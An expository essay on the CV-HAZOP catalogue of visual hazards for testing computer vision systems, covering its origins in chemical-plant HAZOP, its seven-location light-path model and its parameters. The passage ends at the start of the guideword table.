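# The structure of the CV-HAZOP catalogue of visual hazards

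## What CV-HAZOP is and why it was made

CV-HAZOP is a catalogue of situations that can make a computer vision system perform worse. Computer vision programs extract information from images and video, such as how far away a wall is or which pixels belong to a pedestrian. The catalogue has between 947 and 1,470 entries, depending on the version. Entry 125, for example, describes a light source that shines more strongly than expected, so that too much light falls on the scene and the objects it strikes are overexposed in the camera's image. This entry is taken from the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, a copy of the catalogue that other researchers have annotated for their own work.

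Oliver Zendel, Markus Murschitz, Martin Humenberger and Wolfgang Herzner of the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology in Vienna published the catalogue in 2015. *CV-HAZOP*, the paper that introduced it, also credits specialists from Siemens, Heidelberg and the Fraunhofer research institutes. R3-COP, a European project on co-operating robots, funded the work. The catalogue's name combines "CV", for computer vision, with HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, a method chemical engineers use to work out what could go wrong in a plant.

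The catalogue is for people who test vision systems. *Testing Robustness of Computer Vision Systems* (Murschitz, 2018) lists three uses for it: judging an existing collection of test images, combining several collections, and planning a new one.

CV-HAZOP calls each difficulty a visual hazard, meaning an element of a scene, or a relation between elements, that testers know to be hard for vision algorithms, much as an optical illusion is hard for people. In a factory, a hazard is something that can injure someone. In computer vision, as *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (Zendel, 2023) explains, it mostly means a loss in the quality of the sensor data, which makes the system lose some of its function. That can lead to injury if the system steers a car. *WildDash*, by Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, likewise classes a crash or a near miss as a driving hazard, and blur,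 glare and overexposure as visual hazards.

### The testing problem

People who work in computer vision often see an algorithm score well on a public benchmark and then do poorly in the real world. Zendel and colleagues attribute this to the datasets. Every new algorithm is tested on a benchmark dataset, but hardly anyone examines the dataset itself. They cite work by Torralba and Efros, who trained image classifiers to recognise which dataset a picture came from, regardless of what it showed. The classifiers succeeded, so each dataset evidently has its own look, and a good score may partly depend on that look.

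Testing on every possible image would settle the matter, but simple arithmetic rules it out. A greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels has 307,200 pixels, and in the usual 8-bit format each pixel takes one of 256 values. The number of different images is therefore

256^(640 × 480) ≈ 10^739,811.

A computer that checked a million images a second would check about 3 × 10^15 in a century. Many possible images are noise that no working camera would deliver, but excluding those still leaves far too many to test.

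When a program has too many possible inputs to test them all, software testers commonly sort them into equivalence classes, groups whose members the program should handle alike, and test one representative of each. The classes are easy to define for a form that asks for a date of birth: a past date, a future date, and an impossible date such as 30 February. They are harder to define for images, because nobody can write a mathematical definition that includes every image of a tree and excludes all other images. Defining "not a car" is no easier.

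The AIT group sorted images by what makes them hard instead of by what they show. Writing in the magazine ERCIM News, Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger give the example of glare. All images that contain a glare form one class, and certain images can represent it. For self-driving cars, they aim to pick "the right 100 km" instead of driving a million. These figures illustrate the aim and do not come from a trial.

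This way of sorting makes the problem manageable, but it does not define the classes mathematically, so a person still has to look at the picture and decide whether the glare counts. One representative per class may also be too few, since an algorithm can cope with a faint reflection but fail when the sun is low. In work that Zendel reprints in the thesis, the group says that a dataset should ideally contain each hazard at increasing strengths, so that testers can find the point at which an algorithm fails.

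Software engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a program meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it is fit for its job, including in difficult conditions. Stereo vision, the task on which the group first tried the catalogue, illustrates the difference.

A stereo system estimates depth from two synchronised cameras. For a given pixel in the left image it looks for the pixel in the right image that shows the same point of the scene, and it measures how far the point has shifted between the two. This shift is the disparity. Near points shift a lot and distant ones only a little. For two ideal cameras with parallel axes the depth is

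Z = f · B / d,

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the cameras and d the disparity. With a focal length of 700 pixels and cameras half a metre apart, a disparity of 7 pixels puts the point 50 metres away. If the program picks a match two pixels off and reads 5, the answer becomes 70 metres.

A program that carries out this search and formula without bugs passes verification, but it may still fail validation in front of a blank white wall, where every pixel looks like its neighbours and no match is reliable. The hazard in entry 125 can cause the same failure, because an overexposed surface turns uniformly white and loses the texture that matching depends on.

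To score the program, a tester needs the correct output for each test image, called the ground truth. In stereo vision, this is a map of the true disparities or distances. For the Middlebury datasets, which show indoor scenes, it came from patterns of light projected onto the scene, and for KITTI, a collection of road scenes, from a laser scanner. Ground truth is expensive, which limits how much any catalogue can help a tester. An entry can describe an image that a dataset lacks, but someone still has to take that image and establish its ground truth.

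Benchmarking is easy to confuse with validation because both rely on ground truth. A benchmark runs several algorithms on a fixed dataset to rank them. If half the images show the same sunny street, the ranking may still be fair, since every algorithm gets the same images. In validation, such repetition wastes time and lets the common case dominate the average, so an algorithm can fail on every night scene and still get a respectable score. Zendel and colleagues conclude that benchmark datasets are unsuited to validation. They wanted a list from which testers could work out what a validation set must contain and which of its images add nothing new.

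Vision researchers already had methods that they call robust. RANSAC (random sample consensus), for example, fits a model to data while setting aside the points that disagree with it. Safety engineers call a system robust if it handles abnormal situations safely, and a method built to tolerate a familiar kind of noise is not guaranteed to do that with an input nobody foresaw. The group needed a way to foresee more of those inputs and took one from the chemical industry.

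### How an ordinary HAZOP works

HAZOP began at Imperial Chemical Industries in Britain. Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues trace it to the 1970s in their 2022 review, *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*. They write that it became a standard after the 1974 explosion at Flixborough, which killed 28 people at a plant that made an intermediate for nylon.

A HAZOP team examines a plant one section at a time. For a pipe that carries cooling water to a reactor, the team first states what the pipe should do (the design intent), which is to deliver water at a certain rate. It then picks a parameter, such as flow, and goes through a fixed set of guidewords, short prompts that each suggest a way of departing from the intent.

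Applying the guideword "no" to flow gives "no flow". The team asks what could cause that, such as a failed pump or a valve left closed, and what would follow. In one of the review's examples of a cascade, loss of cooling water leads to a runaway reaction, the pressure in the vessel climbs too high and chemicals escape. The guideword "more" gives a higher flow rate than intended, and the team asks what could cause it and what too much cooling would do to the reaction. The team skips combinations of guideword and parameter that have no meaning. For the others, it records the causes, the consequences, the existing safeguards and any changes that should be made, such as adding an alarm or a standby pump.

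The procedure is deliberately tedious because engineers otherwise tend to think of accidents they have already seen. A guideword such as "reverse" makes them consider water flowing backwards in a pipe where that has never happened.

CV-HAZOP keeps this core but produces test images instead of recommendations for a particular plant. A chemical team also weighs how often each event might happen against how bad it would be. The AIT group's entries describe vision systems in general and don't estimate likelihood. If a dataset contains no example of a hazard, the entry serves as an informal specification for the image to add.

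Mocellin and colleagues warn that HAZOP relies on the team's judgement, and that its formal structure can give the team a false sense that the analysis is comprehensive. This applies equally to vision. In 2015, Zendel and colleagues wrote of "an exhaustive checklist", which is more than a HAZOP can deliver. They are more careful in their conclusion, where they say that they do not consider the list final and will update it with lessons from tests and from systems in operation.

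### Why the group chose HAZOP

The group considered two other methods from safety engineering. Failure modes and effects analysis starts from the components of a system and lists the ways each can fail. Some versions also rate how critical each failure is. Fault tree analysis starts from a single accident and works back to its causes. Zendel and colleagues illustrate it with a car that hits the car in front. The collision is at the top of the tree, and below it are "speed too high" and "braking insufficient", joined by a logical AND. The analyst keeps splitting causes until only elementary events remain.

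They give two reasons for preferring HAZOP. It is workable for systems about which the analysts know little at the outset, and its guidewords are a source of ideas that the other methods lack. (They also wanted a method that safety assessors already accept, but all three would have met that condition.)

Fault tree analysis depends on prior knowledge. Mocellin and colleagues classify it as a deductive method for undesired events that somebody has already identified, but the AIT group was looking for events that nobody had yet listed. Failure modes analysis has a different limitation, because it examines how each part fails, and many problems for a vision system involve no failure of any part. For example, a polished floor that reflects the room can mislead a stereo camera even though nothing is wrong with the floor.

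HAZOP still requires some knowledge of the system, though. A HAZOP team in a chemical plant begins by collecting flow diagrams, instrument drawings, equipment specifications and energy balances. No such drawings exist for vision in general, so in their place the group built a model that follows light from its source to the algorithm, and divided it into seven locations. HAZOP looks like a sensible choice on the grounds they give, but they did not run the three methods side by side, and they offer no evidence that a failure modes analysis of the same model would have found fewer hazards.

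### From 2013 to 2023

The catalogue is older than the paper that made it known. AIT's records list a February workshop talk titled *CV HAZOP* (2013). That October, Zendel, Herzner and Murschitz (2013) presented *VITRO* at a robotics symposium in Seoul. The paper describes a system for generating test images from models. Users could select the difficult cases from a list of predefined hazards. Zendel calls this paper a first sketch of the whole approach.

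The catalogue thus began as a component of an image generator. Artificial scenes are very useful for testing because the program that renders them can also produce ground truth that is correct by definition. But a generator can render almost anything, so someone has to decide which scenes are worth rendering. In an ERCIM News article that predates the 2015 paper, Zendel, Herzner and Murschitz write that testers used the catalogue to make this choice, selecting the entries relevant to their application from the more than one thousand it already had.

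The 2015 conference paper separated the catalogue from the generator and offered it as a checklist for any dataset, photographed or rendered. A journal version in 2017 described the method more fully, expanded the experiments and introduced the hazard identifier (HID), a number that testers can use to refer to a single entry (the overexposed objects are HID 125). *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, 2017) rewrote the checklist for stereo vision and used it to compare well-known stereo datasets.

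In the 2015 and 2017 papers, the group applied the checklist only to existing datasets. They used it to build a new dataset, WildDash, which they released in 2018 and which contains driving scenes from around the world. Zendel brought the papers together in a doctoral thesis at TU Wien in April 2023.

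## The model of the vision system and its seven locations

The AIT group models a vision system as a chain that carries information about a scene to a computer program. Suppose a camera is pointed at a foggy street at night. Light from a street lamp crosses the fog and strikes a parked car. Some of it bounces off the car door onto the wet road and travels through more fog to the camera. A lens focuses it on a sensor, which turns it into numbers, and a program uses them to work out where the car is.

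A camera receives only light, so all the program's information about the car must arrive along this chain. Zendel and colleagues distinguish two carriers of information, light outside the system under test and digital data inside it. They also name four ways the information can change on the way: reduction, erasure, transformation and blending. Fog reduces the contrast between the car and the road, and thick smoke erases the car from the image. A strongly curved lens transforms straight edges into bent ones. A shop window blends the goods on display with a reflection of the street.

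In this model, a hazard is any circumstance or relation that causes a loss of information, where information means data to which someone has given a meaning. Claude Shannon's mathematical definition from the 1940s is different. A picture of pure random noise scores very high on his measure because its pixels are unpredictable, but nobody can learn anything about the street from it. The model's looser definition suits its purpose better, but it provides no way to calculate how much information a hazard destroys, so experts have to judge.

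The 2015 paper starts from an ideal state that includes all the necessary data about the scene and every interpretation the task requires. Each later step can only remove information. According to the paper, any generation of light and any interaction of light with the scene distorts and reduces the information. Read literally, this makes a street lamp a hazard, even though the camera would record almost nothing without it. In 2017 the group narrowed the wording to unexpected generation of light and unwanted interaction.

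### What the group borrowed

David Marr's 1982 model of vision started from human perception, and Aloimonos and Shulman later extended it to cover stability and robustness. The AIT group built a new model around the flow of information. The model's 2015 version drew on information theory, the sampling theorem and an equation from computer graphics, and the group added control theory in 2017.

The model's outline comes from information theory. In Shannon's account of communication, a transmitter sends a signal, noise is added along the way, and a receiver tries to recover the message. The scene corresponds to the transmitter and the vision program to the receiver. An analyst using this model will look for problems along the whole path from scene to program, as well as in the program itself.

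Nyquist and Shannon's sampling theorem applies to the step from a continuous scene to separate frames and pixels. To capture a movement that repeats f times a second, a camera must take more than 2f frames a second. If a camera taking 30 frames a second films a wheel with one white spoke that turns 28 times a second, the wheel makes 28/30 of a turn between frames. This looks the same as 1/15 of a turn backwards, so on video the wheel seems to rotate backwards twice a second. HID 357 in the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* covers this false frequency. A similar error occurs in space when a pattern is too fine for the pixels. A distant brick wall can show broad false stripes, called moiré patterns (HID 1091), and a stereo program that matches the wrong parts of a fine repeating texture computes the wrong depth (HID 458).

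From computer graphics came the rendering equation, which James Kajiya published in 1986. Programs that draw realistic images use it to work out how much light leaves a point on a surface in the direction of the viewer:

L_out = L_emitted + ∫ f · L_in · cos θ dω.

L_emitted is the light the point itself gives off. The integral adds up the light arriving from every direction ω. For each direction, L_in is the arriving light, f describes how strongly the surface passes it on towards the viewer, and θ is the angle between the incoming light and a line perpendicular to the surface. Slanting light counts for less because it spreads over a larger area.

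These terms correspond closely to parts of the AIT model. Emission belongs to the light sources, and f to the objects. The equation is recursive because the light that arrives at one point has usually left another. Light in the AIT model can likewise strike one object after another. The usual form of the equation assumes that nothing happens to light between surfaces, whereas the AIT model has a separate location for fog, smoke and water.

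In the model, the flow runs one way, from the light source to the algorithm. The model includes no path by which the algorithm's output changes the next image, as happens when a robot moves its own camera, so feedback appears only in individual rows of the catalogue. HID 137 concerns automatic exposure, where a camera measures the brightness of one image and adjusts the next. The adjustment can go wrong if the light changes faster than expected. HID 1122 concerns the delay while the camera is still exposing an image, which can make a control loop oscillate.

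### From five boxes to seven locations

The 2015 diagram has five boxes: light sources, medium, object, observer and algorithm. The medium is whatever the light passes through, usually air, and the observer is the camera. Zendel and colleagues had drawn this chain in slides from October 2014, with "sensor" in place of "observer". Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger count five locations in their ERCIM News article. The full analysis has seven, because the group added a location for objects in combination and divided the observer in two. The checklist names them Light Sources, Medium, Object, Objects, Observer - Optomechanics, Observer - Electronics and Algorithm.

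The extra location for objects comes from the loop in the diagram. Light can meet several objects before it reaches the camera, and some difficulties arise only between objects, so examining each object alone would miss them. A single chair may be easy for a stereo camera, but a row of identical chairs is hard because the program can match a chair in the left image with its neighbour in the right one (HIDs 584 and 585). In the stereo system described earlier, with a focal length of 700 pixels and cameras half a metre apart, chairs 10 metres away have a correct disparity of 35 pixels. If the chairs are one metre apart, neighbours lie 70 pixels apart in the image. A match with the wrong chair can then give a disparity of 105 pixels, which makes the program place the chair about 3.3 metres away.

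Reflective surfaces illustrate the difference between Object and Objects. HID 478, under Object, covers a surface so shiny that the program fails to recognise the object it belongs to. HID 688, under Objects, covers reflections that create extra visible copies of another object, so the program counts too many. The two locations overlap, though, because HID 321 is listed under Object even though it describes one object partly hidden by another. Objects has its own rows for the same situation, such as HID 617.

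In 2015 the group said it split the observer into optomechanics and electronics for convenience. In 2017 it explained more fully that the split made the analysis less complex and let the experts concentrate on different aspects of taking a picture. Optomechanics covers the lenses, the focus, the aperture (the opening that lets light in), and the position and direction of the cameras. Electronics covers the sensor and the conversion to digital data.

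Rolling shutter appears in the checklist under both Optomechanics (HID 933) and Electronics (HID 1135). It is the effect that makes fast objects look skewed in the image, and it occurs because many sensors read out their pixel rows one after another.

### Where a hazard belongs

Every hazard eventually shows in the output of the algorithm, so experts who sorted hazards by their final effect would end up putting them all in one place. Zendel and colleagues instead assign each hazard to the location where it first occurs. Overexposure shows what this does to the list. It can begin at six of the seven locations:

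| Location | What it covers | A deviation that leads to overexposure |
|---|---|---|
| Light Sources | Lamps, the sun and projectors | The light is too strong (HID 125) |
| Medium | Air, water, fog and particles | The medium is clearer than expected (HID 181) |
| Object | One object and its properties | The surface reflects more than expected (HID 479) |
| Objects | Relations between several objects | Less of the scene lies in shadow than expected (HID 655) |
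| Observer - Optomechanics | Lenses, aperture, and the camera's place and direction | The aperture is open too wide (HID 1043) |
| Observer - Electronics | The sensor and the conversion to digital data | The exposure lasts too long (HID 1120) |
| Algorithm | The program and the computer that runs it | None |

This is useful for creating a test image, since each row gives a different way to do it. It is less convenient for someone who already has the image. A washed-out photograph looks much the same whether the aperture was too wide or the exposure too long, and the tester may have no record of the camera's settings.

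The rule works well when a fault in one place causes trouble in another. For example, a scene with an unusual amount of one colour can disrupt white balance, the camera's automatic colour correction. The checklist puts this hazard under Object (HID 429) because the deviation begins in the scene. If the correction itself is faulty, the hazard belongs under Electronics (HID 1204).

HIDs 66 and 67 are harder to place. They come from asking how a light source could do the opposite of its job. A lamp is also solid, so it can cast a shadow, which may add a false texture to the scene (HID 66) or leave it too dark (HID 67). Strictly, the problem first occurs where light from elsewhere hits the lamp's housing, which would put both rows under Object or Objects. The catalogue lists them under Light Sources, presumably because the experts were examining the lamp when they thought of them. The camera's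 own shadow (HID 53) is also listed there, since it falls on the scene when a lamp is behind the camera.

At HID 89 the experts applied the rule to objects that absorb light and emit it at other wavelengths, such as a fluorescent safety vest, which turns ultraviolet light into visible light. The row is empty except for a note assigning such objects to the Object analysis. That is the right place, because the lamp is working normally and the change happens at the object. However, the experts do not seem to have added the hazard there. None of the Object rows on colour mentions re-emission. HID 434 comes closest, with an object whose colours differ from those expected. HID 953 does describe re-emission, but by a lens.

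An analyst will place a lens reflection under Light Sources if they regard the lamp as out of place, or under Optomechanics if they expect lamps in the picture. In HID 1059, a bright lamp produces a ghost image of the aperture elsewhere in the picture, and a program may then report an object that does not exist. The algorithm makes the false report, but the row is under Optomechanics because the ghost forms in the lens. HID 46, which covers reflections in the optics when a lamp is directly visible to the camera, is under Light Sources.

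Some rows are assigned to a location where no information is lost. In HID 606 no object hides any other, so the camera can see everything, and the resulting clutter causes the program difficulty. The unexpected situation arises among the objects, but information is lost only later, in the algorithm. The rule therefore makes more sense if "first occurs" refers to the first departure from what the designers expected rather than the first loss of information. This reading even covers HID 1130, in which the sensor electronics emit light instead of receiving it. The light flows backwards, but the problem clearly starts in the electronics.

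The locations make it likely that somebody examines each part of the chain, which is what they are needed for in a HAZOP. I would not rely on them to sort hazards into groups that never overlap.

### Interactions that help

Some changes to the light along its path can help the program. A structured-light system, for example, projects a known pattern onto the scene so that even a blank wall has texture to match. The group leaves such interactions off the list because the designers intend them.

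The catalogue does list failures of helpful interactions that the designers relied on. For example, two projectors may interfere with each other, the projected pattern may have too little texture for the system to identify it (HID 104), or the camera may capture only part of the pattern (HID 108).

In an ordinary HAZOP, analysts can use the plant's design intent to decide what is helpful. A catalogue for vision in general has no single intent, so it sometimes lists opposite conditions as hazards. Too few shadows can cause problems for a program that uses them (HID 2), and too many can cause problems for one that does not (HID 4). A structured-light system needs its pattern of light, but another program may mistake that pattern for texture on the object (HID 102).

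The exclusion is not perfect. HID 285 describes a system that mistakes its own movement for the movement of an object, with a note that this is no problem if only relative motion matters. Someone looking for hazards can skip that row or use it as a reminder to check which kind of motion the application needs.

### What the Algorithm location contains

The last location covers everything that happens after the camera delivers its data. Many of its rows concern settings, such as a threshold that is too high (HID 1278) or a value in the wrong units (HID 1284). Others concern a program's history of earlier images. For example, a program can crash if it does not detect that frames are missing (HID 1323).

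The catalogue has separate rows for calibration, in which engineers measure the properties of the cameras, and one of these rows appears to contain a mistake. HID 1407 describes a calibration object that is closer to the camera than the program assumes, and lists the result as a focal length that is too low. In the standard pinhole model of a camera, the calculated focal length would be too high, because the object looks larger than it would at the assumed distance, and a longer focal length would have the same effect. If the object is 1.8 metres away and the program assumes 2 metres, a true focal length of 700 pixels becomes about 778. A stereo system with that error, but with the right distance between its cameras, would place a wall 50 metres away at nearly 56.

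Other rows deal with the computer. The software may take too long (HID 1439), somebody may start the wrong version of a program (HID 1456), or part of the memory may be corrupt (HID 1449). These can cause failures, but they stretch the idea of a visual hazard, since no photograph can show that the wrong version of a program is running. A tester who uses the catalogue to judge a set of images has to check these hazards in some other way.

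The rows on models are the closest to what people now discuss as machine learning. A model here is the program's description of what it expects to find, whether written by a programmer or learned from examples. HID 1350 covers incomplete models, which lead the system to misinterpret the scene. Neighbouring rows give narrower cases. A model may lack an essential situation, so that the program misses things that are there (HID 1352), or its training may have covered too few variants of the task (HID 1353). A pedestrian detector trained without any images of wheelchairs would be an example. The opposite fault is a model so specific that nothing in a new image matches it exactly (HID 1342).

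Several rows concern training. The examples may have wrong labels (HID 1365), or someone may stop the training before the program has learned all the relevant situations (HID 1378). HID 1380 describes a system that keeps learning while in use. If a dangerous situation occurs often enough, the system comes to treat it as normal. A tester with a fixed set of images could easily miss this fault, because it develops only after the test.

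The group drew up its model before deep learning had taken over most of computer vision. In a deep neural network, training sets millions of internal values that together do the work of separate hand-written stages, and the AIT model puts all of this in one box. Training images have their own lighting, weather, cameras and human-added labels, but the model has no second chain for tracing how these affect the program. The Algorithm rows also do not separate the layers of a network or mention images that someone has altered very slightly to fool it.

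The other locations cover part of the problem. HID 198, under Medium, describes a program that fails because it was trained on images taken in unfiltered light and the medium now changes the colours. HID 1225, under Electronics, covers a difference in image noise between training and use. A tester can use such rows to choose which image changes to try on a trained network, even though the model does not describe what happens inside the network.

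## The parameters attached to each location

A location such as the air between a street lamp and a camera is too broad to examine at once. The AIT group therefore gave each location a set of parameters, and the experts went through them one by one, much as a chemical team does with the flow and pressure in a pipe. Zendel and colleagues define parameters as the physical and operational aspects that describe how a location is configured, such as a lamp's brightness or a camera's exposure time.

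The 2015 paper requires only that the set of parameters for each location be "adequate for its characterization". The 2017 paper adds that with too few parameters, the model describes the location insufficiently and the analysis will probably have gaps, while too many make the analysis take too much effort and produce redundant entries.

Each extra parameter gives the experts 17 more combinations to consider, one for each guideword, so the effort is easy to estimate. Gaps are much harder to detect because nobody has a complete list of visual hazards to compare with. The group offers no measure of adequacy, so the experts must use their judgement to choose the parameters. Still, the finished list contains some evidence of both problems.

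### The five parameters of the medium

The 2015 paper prints the full set for one location, the medium. Its parameters are transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles.

Transparency is the factor by which the medium dims light, for each wavelength and each unit of distance. If a mist lets a fraction T of the light through per metre, the fraction left after d metres is T^d. With T = 0.99, the camera receives about 90% of the light coming towards it from a car 10 metres away, but only 37% from a car 100 metres away. HID 194 in the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* covers distant objects that become too faint to detect for this reason. Short distances can also cause errors, since a program that identifies liquids by their colour may fail on a very small sample, whose colour is too weak (HID 193).

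Spectrum is the colour of the medium, meaning which wavelengths it absorbs. Absorption may be the same in all directions (isotropic) or vary with direction (anisotropic). Water absorbs red light more strongly than blue, so a diver's red suit looks almost black at depth. If the medium has nearly the same colour as an object, the contrast between them drops and a program may fail to separate them (HID 200).

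Texture comes from variations in the density of the medium, such as drifting patches of smoke, and from its surfaces, such as waves on water.

Wave properties are polarisation (the direction in which light waves vibrate) and coherence (how well the waves stay in step with each other). Scattering in the medium polarises light, and the effect grows with distance. A camera with a polarising filter will therefore record different colours and contrasts depending on its orientation (HID 234).

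The Particles parameter covers the effects of the particles that make up the medium. Particles smaller than the wavelength of light change the colour of the light that passes (HID 251), those of about the same size produce a fog effect (HID 254), and large ones can look like separate objects (HID 244). A single particle close to the camera may hide part of the scene (HID 267). Having no particles can also be a hazard, for example if a program relies on them to make the flow of a liquid visible (HID 237).

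These definitions overlap. Transparency has a value for each wavelength, so a complete description of it would also give the colour of the medium. More particles usually mean less transparency, and HID 243 refers the reader to the rows on reduced transparency. Some redundancy still seems worthwhile, because an expert who thinks about dust will probably come up with different situations from one who thinks about a dimming factor.

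None of the five definitions mentions refraction, the bending of light as it passes from one substance into another. Refraction is different from dimming, since a tank of clear water still makes an object inside it appear in the wrong place. The experts entered it under transparency anyway (HIDs 188 and 189), so they evidently treated the parameters as starting points for ideas and did not keep strictly to the definitions.

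### The parameters of all seven locations

Every row of the checklist names its parameter, so the sets for the other locations can be read off from it:

| Location | Parameters | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Light Sources | Number, position, area, spectrum, texture, intensity, beam properties, wave properties | 8 |
| Medium | Transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties, particles | 5 |
| Object | Position, size, orientation, complexity, level of detail, spectrum, texture, reflectance, transparency, wave properties | 10 |
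| Objects | Number, positions, occlusion, shadowing, reflectance, transparency, wave | 7 |
| Observer - Optomechanics | Number, field of view, viewing orientation, viewing position, transparency, spectrum, lenses number, lenses geometry, focusing, aperture, wave property, optical point spread function | 12 |
| Observer - Electronics | Exposure and shutter, resolution (spatial), spectral efficiency, quality, quantization/sampling | 5 |
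| Algorithm | Parameters, history, models, calibration, real-time performance, runtime environment | 6 |
| All locations | | 53 |

The level of detail parameter describes how much an object's appearance changes with distance. The optical point spread function describes how the optics spread the light from a single point over neighbouring pixels. Spectral efficiency is the sensor's sensitivity to different colours, and quality mostly means the amount of noise in the image. The Algorithm location has a parameter called "parameters", which refers to the program's settings.

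Speed is not a parameter in the table because guidewords cover it. For example, "Faster" applied to an object's position describes an object that moves faster than expected (HID 305). Shape has no parameter of its own either. The experts divided it between size, which covers a regular shape whose orientation is hard to detect (HID 329), and complexity, which covers a shape contrary to the program's assumptions (HID 381).

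Zendel and colleagues report 52 parameters, but the checklist has 53. They also use 52 to calculate the number of combinations, so it is unlikely to be a misprint. Counting each name only once does not explain the difference, because that gives just 36 names if variants such as "wave" and "wave properties" count as the same. The group may have counted the number and the geometry of the lenses as one parameter, or added a parameter after making the count, but there is no evidence for either explanation. The difference matters little in practice because every row includes its parameter name.

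The experts gave lenses two parameters but combined three kinds of quantization into one, which covers the division of brightness into levels, of space into pixels and of time into frames. This makes the guideword "more" ambiguous. In HID 1244 it means more brightness levels than expected, a finer division, but in HID 1250 it means a lower frame rate than expected, a coarser one. Three separate parameters would have avoided the confusion but would have added 34 combinations to consider.

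Elsewhere the division into parameters may be too fine. Two rows on the point spread function, for blur that is stronger or weaker than expected, refer the reader back to focusing (HIDs 1092 and 1096). The optics also have a parameter for polarisation. An expert short of time could have skipped its row on polarisation that drifts as the equipment ages or changes temperature, since the hazard given is a small influence on image quality "in extreme cases" (HID 1082).

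### One name with several meanings

Some locations share parameter names. This keeps the vocabulary small, but a reader has to know the location to understand the parameter. For example, Texture appears at three locations and means something different at each.

The texture of a light source is a pattern in the light it emits, like that from a slide projector. A regular pattern can reduce the contrast of a surface's own texture (HID 111). If two light sources emit similar patterns, a program may confuse them (HID 116).

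In a medium, texture means uneven density. Fog with thick and thin patches can make one long object look like several, because the camera sees it only through the clearer patches (HID 217). A program may mistake an opaque patch for a solid object (HID 219). The medium can also cast a pattern onto other surfaces (HID 216), as rippling water does on the floor of a swimming pool.

An object's texture is the pattern on its surface. It can mislead a program if it looks like the outline of something else (HID 452), such as a life-size picture of a pedestrian on the side of a bus. Small patterns blur together at a distance (HID 465), and a program may fail to recognise a very large pattern from close up (HID 467).

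The difference is clearest with the guideword "no". A light source without texture is an ordinary lamp that lights the scene evenly. The checklist still counts it as a possible hazard, because stereo matching on smooth objects may need a projected pattern (HID 101). A medium without texture is usually what a camera operator wants, but a program that has to detect the medium may miss it (HID 203). An object without texture, like the blank wall discussed earlier, makes algorithms that depend on texture fail (HID 444).

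The program receives all of these patterns as differences between pixels. Stripes on a floor may be painted on, or they may come from a lamp shining through a blind, and the image alone may not show which. Separate parameters are useful because they lead a tester to create both scenes.

Position changes its meaning in a similar way. A light source with no finite position is infinitely far away, so its rays are parallel (HID 17), as the sun's nearly are. An object has no position when the program cannot define its central point, and the program may then report that one object as several (HID 275). In the optics, transparency includes the shutter, which blocks light until it opens, so HID 932, on a shutter that opens or closes too early, is listed under transparency.

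### Parameters that depend on each other

Ideally, an expert could work out the effect of changing one parameter without knowing the others, but this is often impossible. HID 12 describes several light sources in a regular arrangement, and the experts wrote that both the consequence and the hazard depend on "combined param." For example, a row of street lamps with narrow beams lights the road in alternating bright and dark patches, while the same number of lamps with wide beams lights it fairly evenly.

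Other rows state the condition more precisely. A medium with no distinct colour may go undetected, but only if it is also highly transparent (HID 197). Grey smoke has little colour and is easy to see. HID 403 describes an object that shows the same amount of detail at every distance. This becomes a problem if the object can also have different sizes, because a program may then confuse size with distance. For a camera with focal length f in pixels, an object of size S at distance Z has an image of size

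s = f · S / Z.

With a focal length of 700 pixels, a ball one metre across at 10 metres and a ball two metres across at 20 metres both appear 70 pixels wide. If their surfaces give no further clue, a single camera cannot distinguish them.

The experts worked through every pair of shadowing, reflectance and transparency, which are all parameters of the Objects location. A mirror in shadow is hard to notice, while the things it reflects stand out more, so a program may miss the mirror and take the reflections for real objects (HIDs 666 and 667). Much the same happens with a transparent object in shadow (HIDs 668 and 669). HID 698 covers objects that are both reflective and transparent, such as the shop window mentioned earlier.

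The effect of a parameter can also depend on a parameter of another location. In HID 425, an object of a single pure colour looks dark because the light falling on it contains none of that colour, so the hazard involves the spectra of both the object and the light source. In HID 1198, a filter in the optics interacts with the colour filter on the sensor and skews the colours.

Several rows list an interaction without explaining it. HID 639 lists only a mixture of effects from position and occlusion. HID 1259 describes how the quantization of brightness, space and time can interact only by referring to the rows for "more" and "less", which cover each kind of quantization separately.

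### What varying one parameter at a time leaves out

In this method, the experts apply one guideword to one parameter at a time, so no step requires them to consider two deviations together. They found the combinations above because they happened to think of them while working on a single parameter.

Motion blur shows what can be missed. If an object moves sideways at speed v while the camera exposes the image for a time t, its image smears over

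b = f · v · t / Z

pixels. Take the same focal length of 700 pixels and an object 10 metres away that moves at one metre per second. With an exposure of a thousandth of a second, the blur is 0.07 pixels. Making either the speed or the exposure ten times greater raises it to 0.7 pixels, still less than one pixel. If both are ten times greater, the blur is 7 pixels, as large as the entire disparity of the point 50 metres away in the earlier stereo example.

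The checklist does include this interaction. HID 1121 lists motion blur as a result of long exposure when the movement is too fast, and under HID 904, blur from a moving camera is more likely with longer exposures. But motion blur is familiar to anyone who has used a camera. The experts were less likely to think of an unfamiliar pair of parameters, even though a HAZOP is meant to find unfamiliar hazards.

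Deviations can also cancel each other out. If a lamp is twice as bright as expected (HID 125) and the aperture has half the expected area (HID 1046), the sensor receives the normal amount of light. Testing an algorithm on such an image covers neither overexposure nor underexposure, even though the conditions for both rows are present.

Examining every pair would have been a huge task. The 52 parameters that Zendel and colleagues report form 52 × 51 / 2 = 1,326 pairs. With 17 guidewords for each member of a pair, this gives

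1,326 × 17 × 17 = 383,214

double deviations. At one minute each, a single expert working eight hours a day would need about 800 working days. Many of the pairs would be meaningless, but someone would have to look at them to find that out. Leaving them out was reasonable, although the group could have examined a short list of pairs that seemed likely to interact, such as speed and exposure.

A fault tree handles combinations of conditions better than HAZOP because it can join them with a logical AND. A tester could use the two methods together by taking a hazard from the catalogue, such as a blurred object, and building a small fault tree of the conditions that jointly produce it.

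Someone checking a dataset may find an example for each of two rows and overlook that the two never occur together. For example, one photograph may show a fast car with a short exposure, and another a parked car with a long one. The dataset then contains both deviations but no badly blurred car. A tester who records the hazards of each image separately can at least look up which pairs occur in the same image.

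## The seventeen guidewords and how they were adapted to vision

The experts applied the same guidewords to every parameter. As with the parameters, Zendel and colleagues wanted enough guidewords to cover the subject broadly, but no redundant ones. They chose seventeen: seven basic words that they say every HAZOP uses, five about space and five about time. The meanings and examples in this table are theirs, reworded.

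| Type | Guideword | Meaning | Visual example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No | The parameter gives no information | A surface reflects no light at all |
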